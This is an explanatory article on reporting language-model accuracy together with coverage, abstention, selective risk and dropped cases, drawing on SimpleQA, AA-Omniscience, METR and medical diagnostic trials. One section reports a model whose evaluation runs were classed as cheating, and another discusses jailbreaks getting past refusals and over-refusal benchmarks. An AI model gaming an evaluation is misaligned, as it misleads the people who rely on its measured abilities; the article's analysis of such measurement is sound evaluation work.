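# Reporting AI accuracy together with coverage, abstention and selective risk

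## The counts behind an accuracy figure

Accuracy is the share of test cases (questions, tasks or inputs) that a system gets right. Most leaderboards rank language models by it. Accuracy is sufficient on its own only when the system answers every case and the evaluator scores every answer. Language models often abstain instead, by replying that they do not know, refusing, or referring the user elsewhere. When systems can abstain, two with the same accuracy may differ widely in how often they give false answers.

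Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the field's methods to deep neural networks and described the field as about 60 years old. Researchers in the field report both how many cases a system answers and how often those answers are wrong.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) includes a comparison that supports reporting two figures instead of one. On a test called SimpleQA, the model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. An older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but it gave a wrong answer almost three times as often.

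### Sorting the cases

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, so low scores are part of the design. A language model grades the tested model's responses against the reference answers. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge, and "not attempted" in all other cases.

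One example question from Wei and colleagues is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the men's 2022 World Cup. The answer "Wout Weghorst" is graded correct. A reply that names Weghorst but adds, with some uncertainty, that van Dijk also scored is graded incorrect, and a reply that tells the user to look it up is graded not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

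*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later revision of the benchmark, keeps these three grades. *Cortex* (2026) also keeps them, and its grading instructions add that an answer too vague to make a factual claim counts as not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions, has a further grade of "partially correct" for a reply such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8.

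Some cases never reach the tally at all. A dropped case is one that the evaluator, and not the system, removes from the count before scoring. Unusable output (an empty reply, a reply that breaks off, a reply that repeats itself endlessly) is where evaluators have the most room to choose:

- Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, count empty and truncated replies as wrong when the model answers directly.
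- *REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, treats invalid output like an abstention, so that it lowers coverage and leaves the error rate alone.
- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, drop any question on which one of the compared methods produced unusable output, on the ground that an invalid answer has no meaningful confidence score.

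So the same blank reply can be wrong, abstained or dropped, depending on who runs the test.

Each case is therefore counted once, as correct (C), wrong (W), abstained (A) or dropped (D). The total number of cases is N = C + W + A + D.

### Five measures from four counts

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | Share of all cases that the system answers |
| Overall accuracy | C / N | Share of all cases answered correctly |
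| Selective risk | W / (C + W) | Share of answered cases that are wrong |
| Generalized risk | W / N | Share of all cases that are answered and wrong |
| Net score | (C − W) / N | Correct answers minus wrong answers, as a share of all cases |

Evaluators who drop cases normally divide by C + W + A, so the published figures describe a smaller test than the one the system was given. Adding the dropped cases (D) back to the denominator makes coverage, overall accuracy and generalized risk minimum values, because the system may have answered some of those cases, rightly or wrongly. Selective risk doesn't include D, so readers can't tell from it whether any cases were dropped.

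Selective risk and generalized risk are easy to confuse. Multiplying selective risk by coverage gives generalized risk, since the term C + W cancels. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain the difference in terms of probability. Selective risk is the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system chose to answer, which is what a patient wants to know after the system has accepted her scan and returned a diagnosis. Generalized risk is the probability that a case entering the system becomes an undetected error, which is what a hospital would want to know when planning for all its patients.

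The same quantities also appear under other names. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses "acceptance rate" for coverage, "reliable accuracy" for one minus selective risk, and "effective reliability" for the net score. The Omniscience Index of Jackson and colleagues is the net score times 100. The survey also keeps a separate count for questions on which a model should abstain. SimpleQA has no such questions by design.

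"Hallucination rate" needs the most care because its definition varies. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the source of the SimpleQA figures, it means the generalized risk, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions. Jackson and colleagues define it as wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions. On the SimpleQA counts, their formula gives 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini, while OpenAI's gives 26% and 75%. The system card also describes SimpleQA as measuring "accuracy for attempted answers", but its accuracy figures must be shares of all questions. If they were shares of attempted answers, accuracy and error rate would add up to 100%, but for gpt-5-thinking-mini they add up to 48%.

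### The two models compared

OpenAI's three rates sum to 100% for each model, so D is zero and the formulas apply directly. The last column is for a hypothetical system that abstains on every question.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better of the two | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 48% | 99% | o4-mini | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 22% | 24% | o4-mini | 0% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% | gpt-5-thinking-mini | undefined |
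| Generalized risk | 26% | 75% | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0% |
| Net score | −4% | −51% | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0% |

The ranking flips because each measure treats abstentions differently, though this usually goes unstated. As Zhang and colleagues point out, overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate (over all questions) counts it as a correct one, and the net score puts it halfway between. Selective risk excludes abstentions. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave 51 more answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Its overall accuracy is therefore two percentage points higher, although anyone who minds wrong answers at all would consider this a very bad trade.

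The two-point lead in accuracy is also fragile. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists o4-mini's SimpleQA results to three decimals, as 0.234 right and 0.750 wrong. The accuracy rounds to 23%, not the 24% in the other two documents, so the figures probably come from slightly different runs. Selective risk is 76% either way. A difference this small matters for a gap of one or two points in accuracy, but not for the 49-point gap in wrong answers.

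Heavy abstention can give a model a low generalized risk even when most of its answers are wrong. A third small model in the system card, gpt-5-thinking-nano, got 11% of the questions right and 31% wrong. Its generalized risk is less than half of o4-mini's because it answered only 42% of the questions. Of those answers, 74% were wrong, against 76% for o4-mini, so a user who has just received an answer from the nano model has almost no more reason to believe it than an answer from o4-mini.

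The column for the system that always abstains shows a generalized risk of zero and a better net score than either real model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their index, on which a model that never answered would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested. They add that the case is rare in practice, since the lowest attempt rate among those models was 42%. Selective risk for a system that never answers is zero divided by zero, so a report should give it as "undefined", not "0%". Selective risk is also uninformative when a system answers very few questions. For example, a system that answers a single question correctly and abstains on the other 4,325 has a selective risk of zero.

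### Confidence and the threshold

An operator can often set how frequently a system abstains, usually by choosing a confidence threshold. The system gives each answer a confidence score and abstains when the score is below the threshold.

There are many ways to get the score. Wei and colleagues asked models to state a percentage, and in a separate experiment put the same question to a model 100 times and took the frequency of the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues used the average probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, the model's own verdict on whether its answer was true, the agreement in meaning among ten further responses, and a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For setting a threshold, only the order matters. A score that puts the answers in the right order works even if its values are far off as probabilities. (The gap between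 how confident a system says it is and how often it is right, the calibration error, is a separate property.)

The table ranks ten invented cases by confidence. The last three columns in each row give the results if the operator sets the threshold at that row, so that the system answers that case and all those above it.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
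|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.93 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.88 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.82 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.75 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.66 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.58 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.47 | right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.35 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

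Raising the threshold means moving up the table. With no threshold, the system answers everything and is wrong on 40%. At 0.66, it answers six cases and is wrong on one, a selective risk of 17%. Coverage and risk usually fall together in this way. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It was wrong on 5.7% of the images it answered at 98% coverage, and on 0.9% at 79% coverage.

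Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, but not always. Going from 0.66 to 0.88 raises it from 17% to 33%, because the system withholds three right answers and keeps a confident wrong one. Generalized risk, in the last column, never rises with the threshold, because a higher threshold can remove wrong answers but cannot add any. Selective risk would fall steadily only if every right answer ranked above every wrong one, and Geifman and El-Yaniv say that nobody can expect such a ranking.

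The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, and some researchers summarize it as the area under the curve. OpenAI's comparison has only one point for each model, at 48% and 99% coverage, which limits the conclusions it can support. In a more extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) and the second has the higher overall accuracy (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't establish which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%.

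For the two OpenAI models, the counts at least set bounds on o4-mini's selective risk at the newer model's coverage. Suppose o4-mini withheld answers until it too covered 48% of the questions. If its confidence scores ranked its answers perfectly, it would keep all 24 of its right answers and 24 wrong ones, for a selective risk of 50%. If they ranked its answers no better than chance, the risk would stay at about 76%. The newer model's 54% is near the low end of that range, so o4-mini would need almost perfect confidence scores to match it. The published figures don't show how good its scores are.

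### Five views on what to report

People who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about which figures to report. On the strictest view, every non-answer is a failure because the person who asked still has no answer, so overall accuracy should be the headline figure. Others want evaluators to set penalties for wrong answers and abstentions before the test and score systems by them. Others would publish the whole trade-off between risk and coverage and let readers choose the point that suits them. Where an error could do serious harm, some would first set a maximum error rate, then measure how many cases a system can answer without exceeding it. Some would evaluate the whole process around the system, including what happens to the cases it escalates, meaning those it passes to a person or another system for a decision.

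## How dropped cases, easy samples and harmless abstentions raise a score

An evaluator can raise almost any of these figures without changing the system, by choosing easier cases or removing cases that the system failed. A measure that doesn't penalize abstentions has a similar effect, because a system can then improve its score by answering fewer questions. Evaluators often have good reasons for doing these things, but a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how much these choices raised it.

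### Easy samples

A system that gets 90% of easy cases right and 40% of hard ones would score 80% on a test with 80 easy and 20 hard cases (72 + 8 right), but 65% on a test with 50 of each (45 + 20 right). If e is the share of easy cases, overall accuracy is 0.9e + 0.4(1 − e), so every ten-point increase in that share adds five points to the score.

The mix of easy and hard cases can also reverse a ranking when a rival, system Y, is a little worse than this one (system X) on easy cases and much better on hard ones.

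| Share of easy cases | System X (90% on easy, 40% on hard) | System Y (80% on easy, 70% on hard) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 78% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 20% | 50% | 72% |

System X leads only when more than three quarters of the cases are easy. A leaderboard with 80% easy cases and 20% hard ones would rank it first, and a buyer with mostly hard cases would pick the wrong system. Separate accuracy figures for easy and hard cases would let the buyer recalculate overall accuracy for their own mix.

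Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias, and have known about it for decades. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, warned that a diagnostic test may do very well on patients who are plainly ill but poorly on the less clear-cut patients doctors need it for. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect for the dipstick test for urinary tract infection. The dipstick detected 92% of infections in patients whose symptoms made an infection likely before the test, but only 56% in the other patients.

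The same dipstick test can detect a disease more often in one group of patients than in another, because some patients have a form of the disease that is harder to detect. Labels such as "hard" in an AI benchmark can hide similar differences. Two tests that are each 20% hard cases may still differ in how hard those cases are.

Evaluators can also change the mix of easy and hard items on purpose by removing saturated items, which nearly every strong model now gets right. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs AA-Omniscience, does this with CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems. Seven frontier models solved 30 of the second version's 70 problems in all five attempts, so the company uses only the other 40, the "hard subset", in its composite ranking of models. A model that solves all 30 easier problems and half of the rest scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the subset.

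The subset makes small differences between strong models easier to see, since one extra problem adds 2.5 points instead of 1.4. But the subset score doesn't show when a small model can't solve ten of the 30 easier problems, or when a new model has become worse at them.

### Dropped cases

System X scores 80% on the earlier test with 80 easy and 20 hard cases. If the evaluator drops ten typical hard cases, perhaps because the runs timed out, system X has 72 right answers on the easy cases and 4 on the remaining hard ones. That is 76 out of 90, so the published accuracy rises to 84%.

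A reader who knows how many cases the evaluator dropped can put bounds on full-test accuracy. Out of 100 cases, the system would have 76 right if it failed all ten dropped cases and 86 right if it passed them all, so its full-test accuracy is between 76% and 86%. In the notation of the four counts, the bounds are C/N and (C + D)/N, and they differ by the share of cases dropped. The published figure, C/(N − D), always falls within these bounds, so it can look reasonable even when it is several points too high.

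The size of the error depends on which cases go missing. It equals the share dropped, multiplied by the gap between accuracy on the kept cases and accuracy on the dropped ones. Here that is 10% of the gap between 84.4% and 40%, or 4.4 points. If the evaluator had dropped ten cases at random, the expected error would be zero. If the ten had all come from the twelve hard cases that the system failed, the published figure would be 80 out of 90, or 89%, and the true figure would sit at the very bottom of the bounds. (Dropping confident mistakes would also hide calibration error.)

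Cases are rarely dropped at random. A system is more likely to time out, crash or run out of space on long and difficult cases, and those failures are common reasons for dropping a case. Some evaluators guard against this by fixing the denominator in advance. In GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, Artificial Analysis makes 500 attempts per model and scores errors and missing attempts as zero, which gives the lower bound on the model's score. Across its tests, it retries failed requests up to 30 times and withholds a model's result if persistent failures have affected it.

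Sometimes it is useful to report scores both with and without the dropped questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, includes images that text-only models can't see. In its original evaluation, Artificial Analysis leaves out the image questions for every model and uses 2,158 of the 2,500 questions. For HLE-Diamond, a newer set of 1,000 questions of which 272 have images, the company sends text-only models the text alone but grades them on all 1,000. On that set, a text-only model that got 40% of the text questions and none of the image questions right would score 29%, or 40% if the image questions were left out. The higher score suits a user who will only send text.

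#### Cheating runs in METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an extreme example in its June 2026 post on the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR classed some of the model's runs as cheating, and the measured time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs.

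| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The first and last rows work like the bounds in the 100-case example, and the figure with the runs discarded lies between them. Discarding the runs multiplies the horizon by more than six. It amounts to assuming that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. That seems generous, since a model may well cheat most on the tasks it can't otherwise do.

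The range is wide partly because METR gets the horizon from a curve fitted to success rates at different task lengths. A few runs on the longest tasks can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%. METR says the June figures are not robust, and in May it had already said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, a limit that both of the larger figures far exceed. The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three, as a cautious estimate of what the model can do without cheating.

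#### Agreement without ties

Dropping cases can also inflate agreement between judges. An influential early example is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether GPT-4 could replace people in comparing two chatbot replies. A judge could choose either reply or call a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and if its two verdicts differed, the researchers recorded a tie.

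On the first turn of the conversations, GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 66% of votes with ties included and 85% with ties excluded. Two human judges agreed with each other on 63% of votes with ties and 81% without. The paper's abstract reports agreement of "over 80%".

Leaving out ties reduced the comparison from 1,343 votes to 859. The two percentages imply that GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on only about a third of the 484 excluded votes, roughly what chance would produce with three possible verdicts. Chance agreement on the remaining votes was also higher, at 50%, because only two verdicts were left. GPT-4's agreement with people matched the agreement between people whether or not ties were counted, so the paper's main comparison still holds. But the 85% figure covers only pairs on which both judges had a clear preference, so it overstates how reliable an AI judge is in general.

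### Broken and saturated items

Some cases should be dropped, such as questions whose reference answer is wrong. Scoring against a wrong answer penalizes systems that solve the problem correctly and rewards those that repeat the question writer's mistake, so keeping such a question just to have a complete denominator would make the test worse.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, is a recent example. Its hardest level, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it launched in July 2025 and has 43 in the corrected version Epoch published in June 2026. The revision addressed errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath. If all seven missing Tier 4 problems had wrong reference answers, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 86% on the old set.

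The bounds don't apply to broken problems, because they estimate how the system would have done on the missing cases and a broken problem has no valid result. A timed-out run can be included in the bounds because the question was sound and the system might have answered it. A flaw in a question affects every system's test, so the evaluator can remove the question for all of them and recalculate the older scores. An evaluator who drops a question for only one system, because of what that system did with it, gives that system a different test from the others.

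Removing broken questions from a test, even honestly, can inflate a model's score if the evaluator looks for them only in the obvious place, among the questions that strong models fail. Suppose a test has 90 sound questions and 10 broken ones, and a model is marked right on 60 of the sound ones and 3 of the broken ones. Its score is 63%. An audit of its failures finds and removes the 7 broken questions it was marked wrong on but misses the 3 it got right by luck, so its score becomes 63 out of 93, or 68%. A full audit would have given 60 out of 90, or 67%. The difference is small, but it always favours the model. Checking a sample of the questions the model passed as well would reveal this bias.

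### Abstentions in AA-Omniscience

The third way to raise a score, treating abstentions as harmless, keeps every case in the test. AA-Omniscience shows this clearly because its three measures treat abstentions differently.

Jackson and colleagues built the original 6,000 questions with an automated agent that drew facts from authoritative sources in 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The agent removed or revised ambiguous questions, and the team tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, so abstention rates on this benchmark may be higher than in an ordinary conversation.

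The table gives the formula for each measure, with c for correct replies, i for incorrect, p for partially correct and a for not attempted. It also shows what happens when a model replaces one of its answers with an abstention.

| Measure | Formula | Withholding a wrong answer | Withholding a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | No change | Worse |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | Better | Worse |
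| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | Better | Better |

When the hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, a model can lower it by abstaining on questions it would have got right. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20, has a hallucination rate of 20 out of 40, or 50%. If it also abstained on 20 of the questions it had been getting right, the rate would fall to 20 out of 60, or 33%, even though the model would make the same 20 mistakes and be less useful.

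The hallucination rate is meant to show how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer. But the formula counts every question the model didn't answer correctly as one it didn't know, even if the model had a correct answer and withheld it.

The hallucination rate is also a poor guide to whether to believe an answer. In the launch results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 (at its "high" reasoning setting) had 39% and 81%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives wrong answers on about 22% of questions for Haiku and 49% for GPT-5. Leaving aside partially correct replies, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku made far fewer mistakes in total, and Jackson and colleagues place it among the models with higher reliability, but the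 answers it gave were no more trustworthy than GPT-5's.

#### A one-billion-parameter leader

As of September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B is a very small model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

That rate and the model's net score, which was −1 according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), limit how accurate it could have been. Allowing for rounding, a hallucination rate of 1% means the model answered at most 1.5% of the questions wrongly. A net score of −1 means its wrong answers exceeded its right ones by at least half a percentage point. Its accuracy was therefore at most about 1%, or 60 questions out of 6,000, and may have been close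 to zero. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the same leaderboard, got 67%.

MiniCPM5-1B led the table because it almost never answered. The same rounding limits imply that at least 60% of the answers it did give were wrong, again leaving aside partially correct ones.

Artificial Analysis describes abstaining as "the more honest posture" and notes that comparable small models had net scores between −70 and −89. That defence has some force, because a model with a net score of −89 must be wrong on at least 89% of the questions, and a user would be better off with one that abstains. But the leaderboard position can lead readers to mistake avoiding false statements for answering correctly.

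On the discussion page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user asked whether the model's result was a mistake, called the model "almost the ideal Database/Knowledge Retrieval Engine" and offered to add the result to its description. Someone apparently from the development team replied that a small model can get such a rate by frequently refusing to answer. They recommended reading the figure together with answer rate and accuracy, and said this was why the team had not advertised it.

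The larger MiniCPM5-2B is a less extreme case. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions, with an accuracy of 8% and a net score of −12, so it answered about 20% of all questions wrongly. Qwen3.5 9B, which has roughly four times as many parameters, had an accuracy of 16% and a net score of −53, so it answered 69% wrongly. MiniCPM5-2B gave half as many right answers and less than a third as many wrong ones, though about seven in ten of its attempts were still wrong. Neither model is a good source of facts, but a user who doesn't check the answers would be misled much less often by MiniCPM5-2B.

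#### Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon

The choice of measure also affects which of the strongest models ranks first. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a revised version of the benchmark with 3,000 questions. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score.

Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The difference between them is the share of wrong answers, 22%, which leaves 10% for abstentions and partially correct replies. (The entry's label, "Default Fallback", indicates that another model may have stepped in on some questions.)

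Carbon's accuracy follows from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%. Let r be the share of right answers and w the share of wrong ones. Then r − w = 0.54 and w = 0.11(1 − r). Substituting for w gives 1.11r = 0.65, so r is 0.586 and w is 0.046. The table converts both sets of shares to approximate counts. Rounding in the published figures could shift these counts by a few dozen.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
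|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 2,040 | 1,760 |
| Wrong answers | 660 | 140 |
| Abstentions and partially correct replies | 300 | 1,100 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 59% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 24% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 gave about 280 more right answers than Carbon and about 520 more wrong ones. It therefore ranks above Carbon on accuracy but below it on net score, and both rankings are correct. Someone who can easily check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is the safer choice for someone who can't.

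A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so each of the three measures had a different leader. It wasn't among the top three on net score, so its net score was at most 46, Fable 5.1's score. Together, these two figures imply that it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis also uses these measures in its composite ranking, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. On these two components, Carbon earns about 10.3 points out of 15 and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. A system that abstained on every question would earn 5 points. So would one that answered every question and got half right, because its hallucination rate would be 100%, though few people choosing a general-purpose model would consider the two equally good.

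#### The v1.1 revision

Artificial Analysis changed the questions as well as their number. It removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published with the first version, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Removing saturated questions changes some measures more than others. Suppose the earlier model, with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, is scored again after the evaluator removes 30 of the questions the model got right.

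| Measure | All 100 questions | After removing 30 it got right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 43% |
| Net score | 40 | 14 |
| Selective risk | 25% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

The hallucination rate stays the same because right answers don't enter its formula. The other three measures get worse, although the model behaves identically on the remaining questions. This matches Artificial Analysis's explanation that most models score lower on the new version because of the dataset, not because the models have become worse.

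Fable 5.1 is an exception, as its accuracy rose from 67% to 68% and its net score from 43 to 46. Removing easy questions can't explain a rise, so the new and corrected questions were presumably easier for it. The two results may also come from slightly different set-ups. A one-point change in accuracy between versions of the question set is therefore not evidence that the model improved.

The company also tested whether its public questions are an easy sample of the full set. Across 86 models at the launch of v1.1, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. This is good evidence that the public questions were as hard as the private ones at launch. It doesn't rule out a later gap, since developers could train on the public questions once they were available.

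### Refusals in safety and capability tests

Evaluators score refusals in opposite ways depending on the test's purpose. Many safety tests send a system harmful requests and report the share it refuses, so each refusal is a success. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, usually count correct answers, so a refusal scores the same as a failed attempt.

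Suppose a system receives 100 technical questions about a dangerous subject. It refuses 60 and answers 40, 30 of them correctly. It was right on 75% of the questions it answered, but a capability test that counts refusals as wrong would report an accuracy of 30%, which may be low enough to reassure readers. The bounds for dropped cases also apply to refused questions, so the system's real ability could be anywhere from 30%, if it would have answered all 60 incorrectly, to 90%, if it would have answered them all correctly.

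The range matters because people can get around refusals. A user may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a system to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and anyone who can download a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing. A low score that comes from refusals therefore gives much weaker assurance than one that comes from wrong answers, so developers often run capability tests on versions that rarely refuse. For example, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version to comply with harmful requests and tested that too.

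In a safety test, the same 100 replies give a refusal rate of 60%, which doesn't measure the quality of the other 40 replies. A weaker system that refused only 40 questions and answered the rest with nonsense would look less safe, although it would give an attacker nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) therefore grades how specific and convincing a reply is, as well as whether the system refused. It found that jailbreaks which get past refusals often make the answers worse, so counting every non-refusal as a successful attack exaggerates the danger.

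A test made up only of harmful requests can also hide excessive refusal, because a system that refuses everything would score 100%. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by pairing 200 prompts that a system should refuse with 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A system that refuses everything would score zero on the harmless prompts.

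A model can also appear cautious when it is actually incapable. If a grader counts "I don't know how to do that" as a refusal, a small model may get a good safety score because it lacks the knowledge to do harm. A larger model with the same safety training may have that knowledge and comply.

For agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions, doing nothing is the equivalent of refusing everything. An idle agent never deletes the wrong file or emails the wrong customer, so a test that counted only violations would give it a perfect score. AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office software, avoids this. Artificial Analysis gives a task zero if the agent breaks any of the test's rules against side effects, and otherwise scores it by the share of objectives the agent completed. An idle agent scores zero because it completes no objectives.

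## The view that every non-answer should count as a failure

An agent that does nothing scores zero on AutomationBench-AA. Supporters of overall accuracy would apply the same rule to every test, giving credit only for right answers.

Counting every non-answer as a failure gives every system the same denominator. Under selective risk, a system that answers 48% of the questions and one that answers 99% are scored on different sets of questions, each determined by what the system chose to answer. Abstaining also can't raise the score when it counts as a failure, so a model like MiniCPM5-1B couldn't rank first by almost never answering.

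The rule also spares evaluators some awkward decisions. Blank replies, refusals, crashes and "I'm not sure" all score zero, so evaluators don't have to decide whether a hedged reply counts as an abstention. They also don't have to choose a penalty for wrong answers.

The main argument for this view is that a user who asks for a diagnosis or a bug fix and gets "I don't know" still has the problem. An abstention may well be better than a wrong answer, but someone else still has to handle the case. Medicine, biometrics and forensic science all faced the question of how to count non-answers before it arose for language models, and they settled it in different ways.

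### Inconclusive results in medicine

Researchers who study a diagnostic test usually sort patients into a four-cell table by whether the test was positive and whether the patient had the disease. From this they calculate sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the test clears. A patient whose scan is too blurred to read doesn't fit any of the four cells, so researchers may be tempted to leave that patient out.

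*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a stricter approach, called intention-to-diagnose analysis. Researchers add a row for inconclusive results to the results table and count each one against the test, as a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. Without such a rule, researchers have a lot of freedom in how they handle these results. For example, if calcium deposits make part of an artery unreadable on a heart scan, researchers might call that part diseased, call it healthy, leave it out, or leave out the whole patient.

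Some methodologists would treat a failed test separately from an unclear result. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, reports that Shinkins and colleagues would keep valid inconclusive results in the main table and put invalid ones in another table with the missing values. For a language model, "I don't know" would go in the main table and a timeout in the other.

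Researchers have already applied intention-to-diagnose analysis to a chatbot. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (2026) tested ChatGPT on 155 malignant and 145 benign masses, and counted an inconclusive reply as a misclassification in either group. Counting these replies as negative results would have marked ChatGPT correct on every benign mass for which it reached no conclusion. The researchers also reported results that excluded inconclusive replies.

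#### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in any field of medicine. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that supported the FDA's decision.

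Staff at ten primary care sites took the photographs after four hours of training. If the system rejected the images, the staff could make up to three attempts, then dilate the patient's pupils and make up to three more. Of the 900 people who enrolled, 852 completed the procedures and received a reference diagnosis from expert readers. The system gave a result for 819 of them and reported insufficient image quality for the other 33, of whom 10 had the disease.

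Abràmoff and colleagues excluded those 33 patients from sensitivity and specificity. They reported them separately through an "imageability" rate of 96.1%, which is the system's coverage of the 852 patients. Their counts are detailed enough for readers to calculate how the results would change if the 33 were treated differently.

| Treatment of the 33 ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
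|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Count them as failures (intention to diagnose) | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Count them as referrals to an eye doctor | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

Counting the ungradable patients as failures gives a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83%, which is below the 85% that the paper gives as its endpoint. The trial would probably still have succeeded, because its formal test was whether sensitivity was convincingly above 75%, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 77%.

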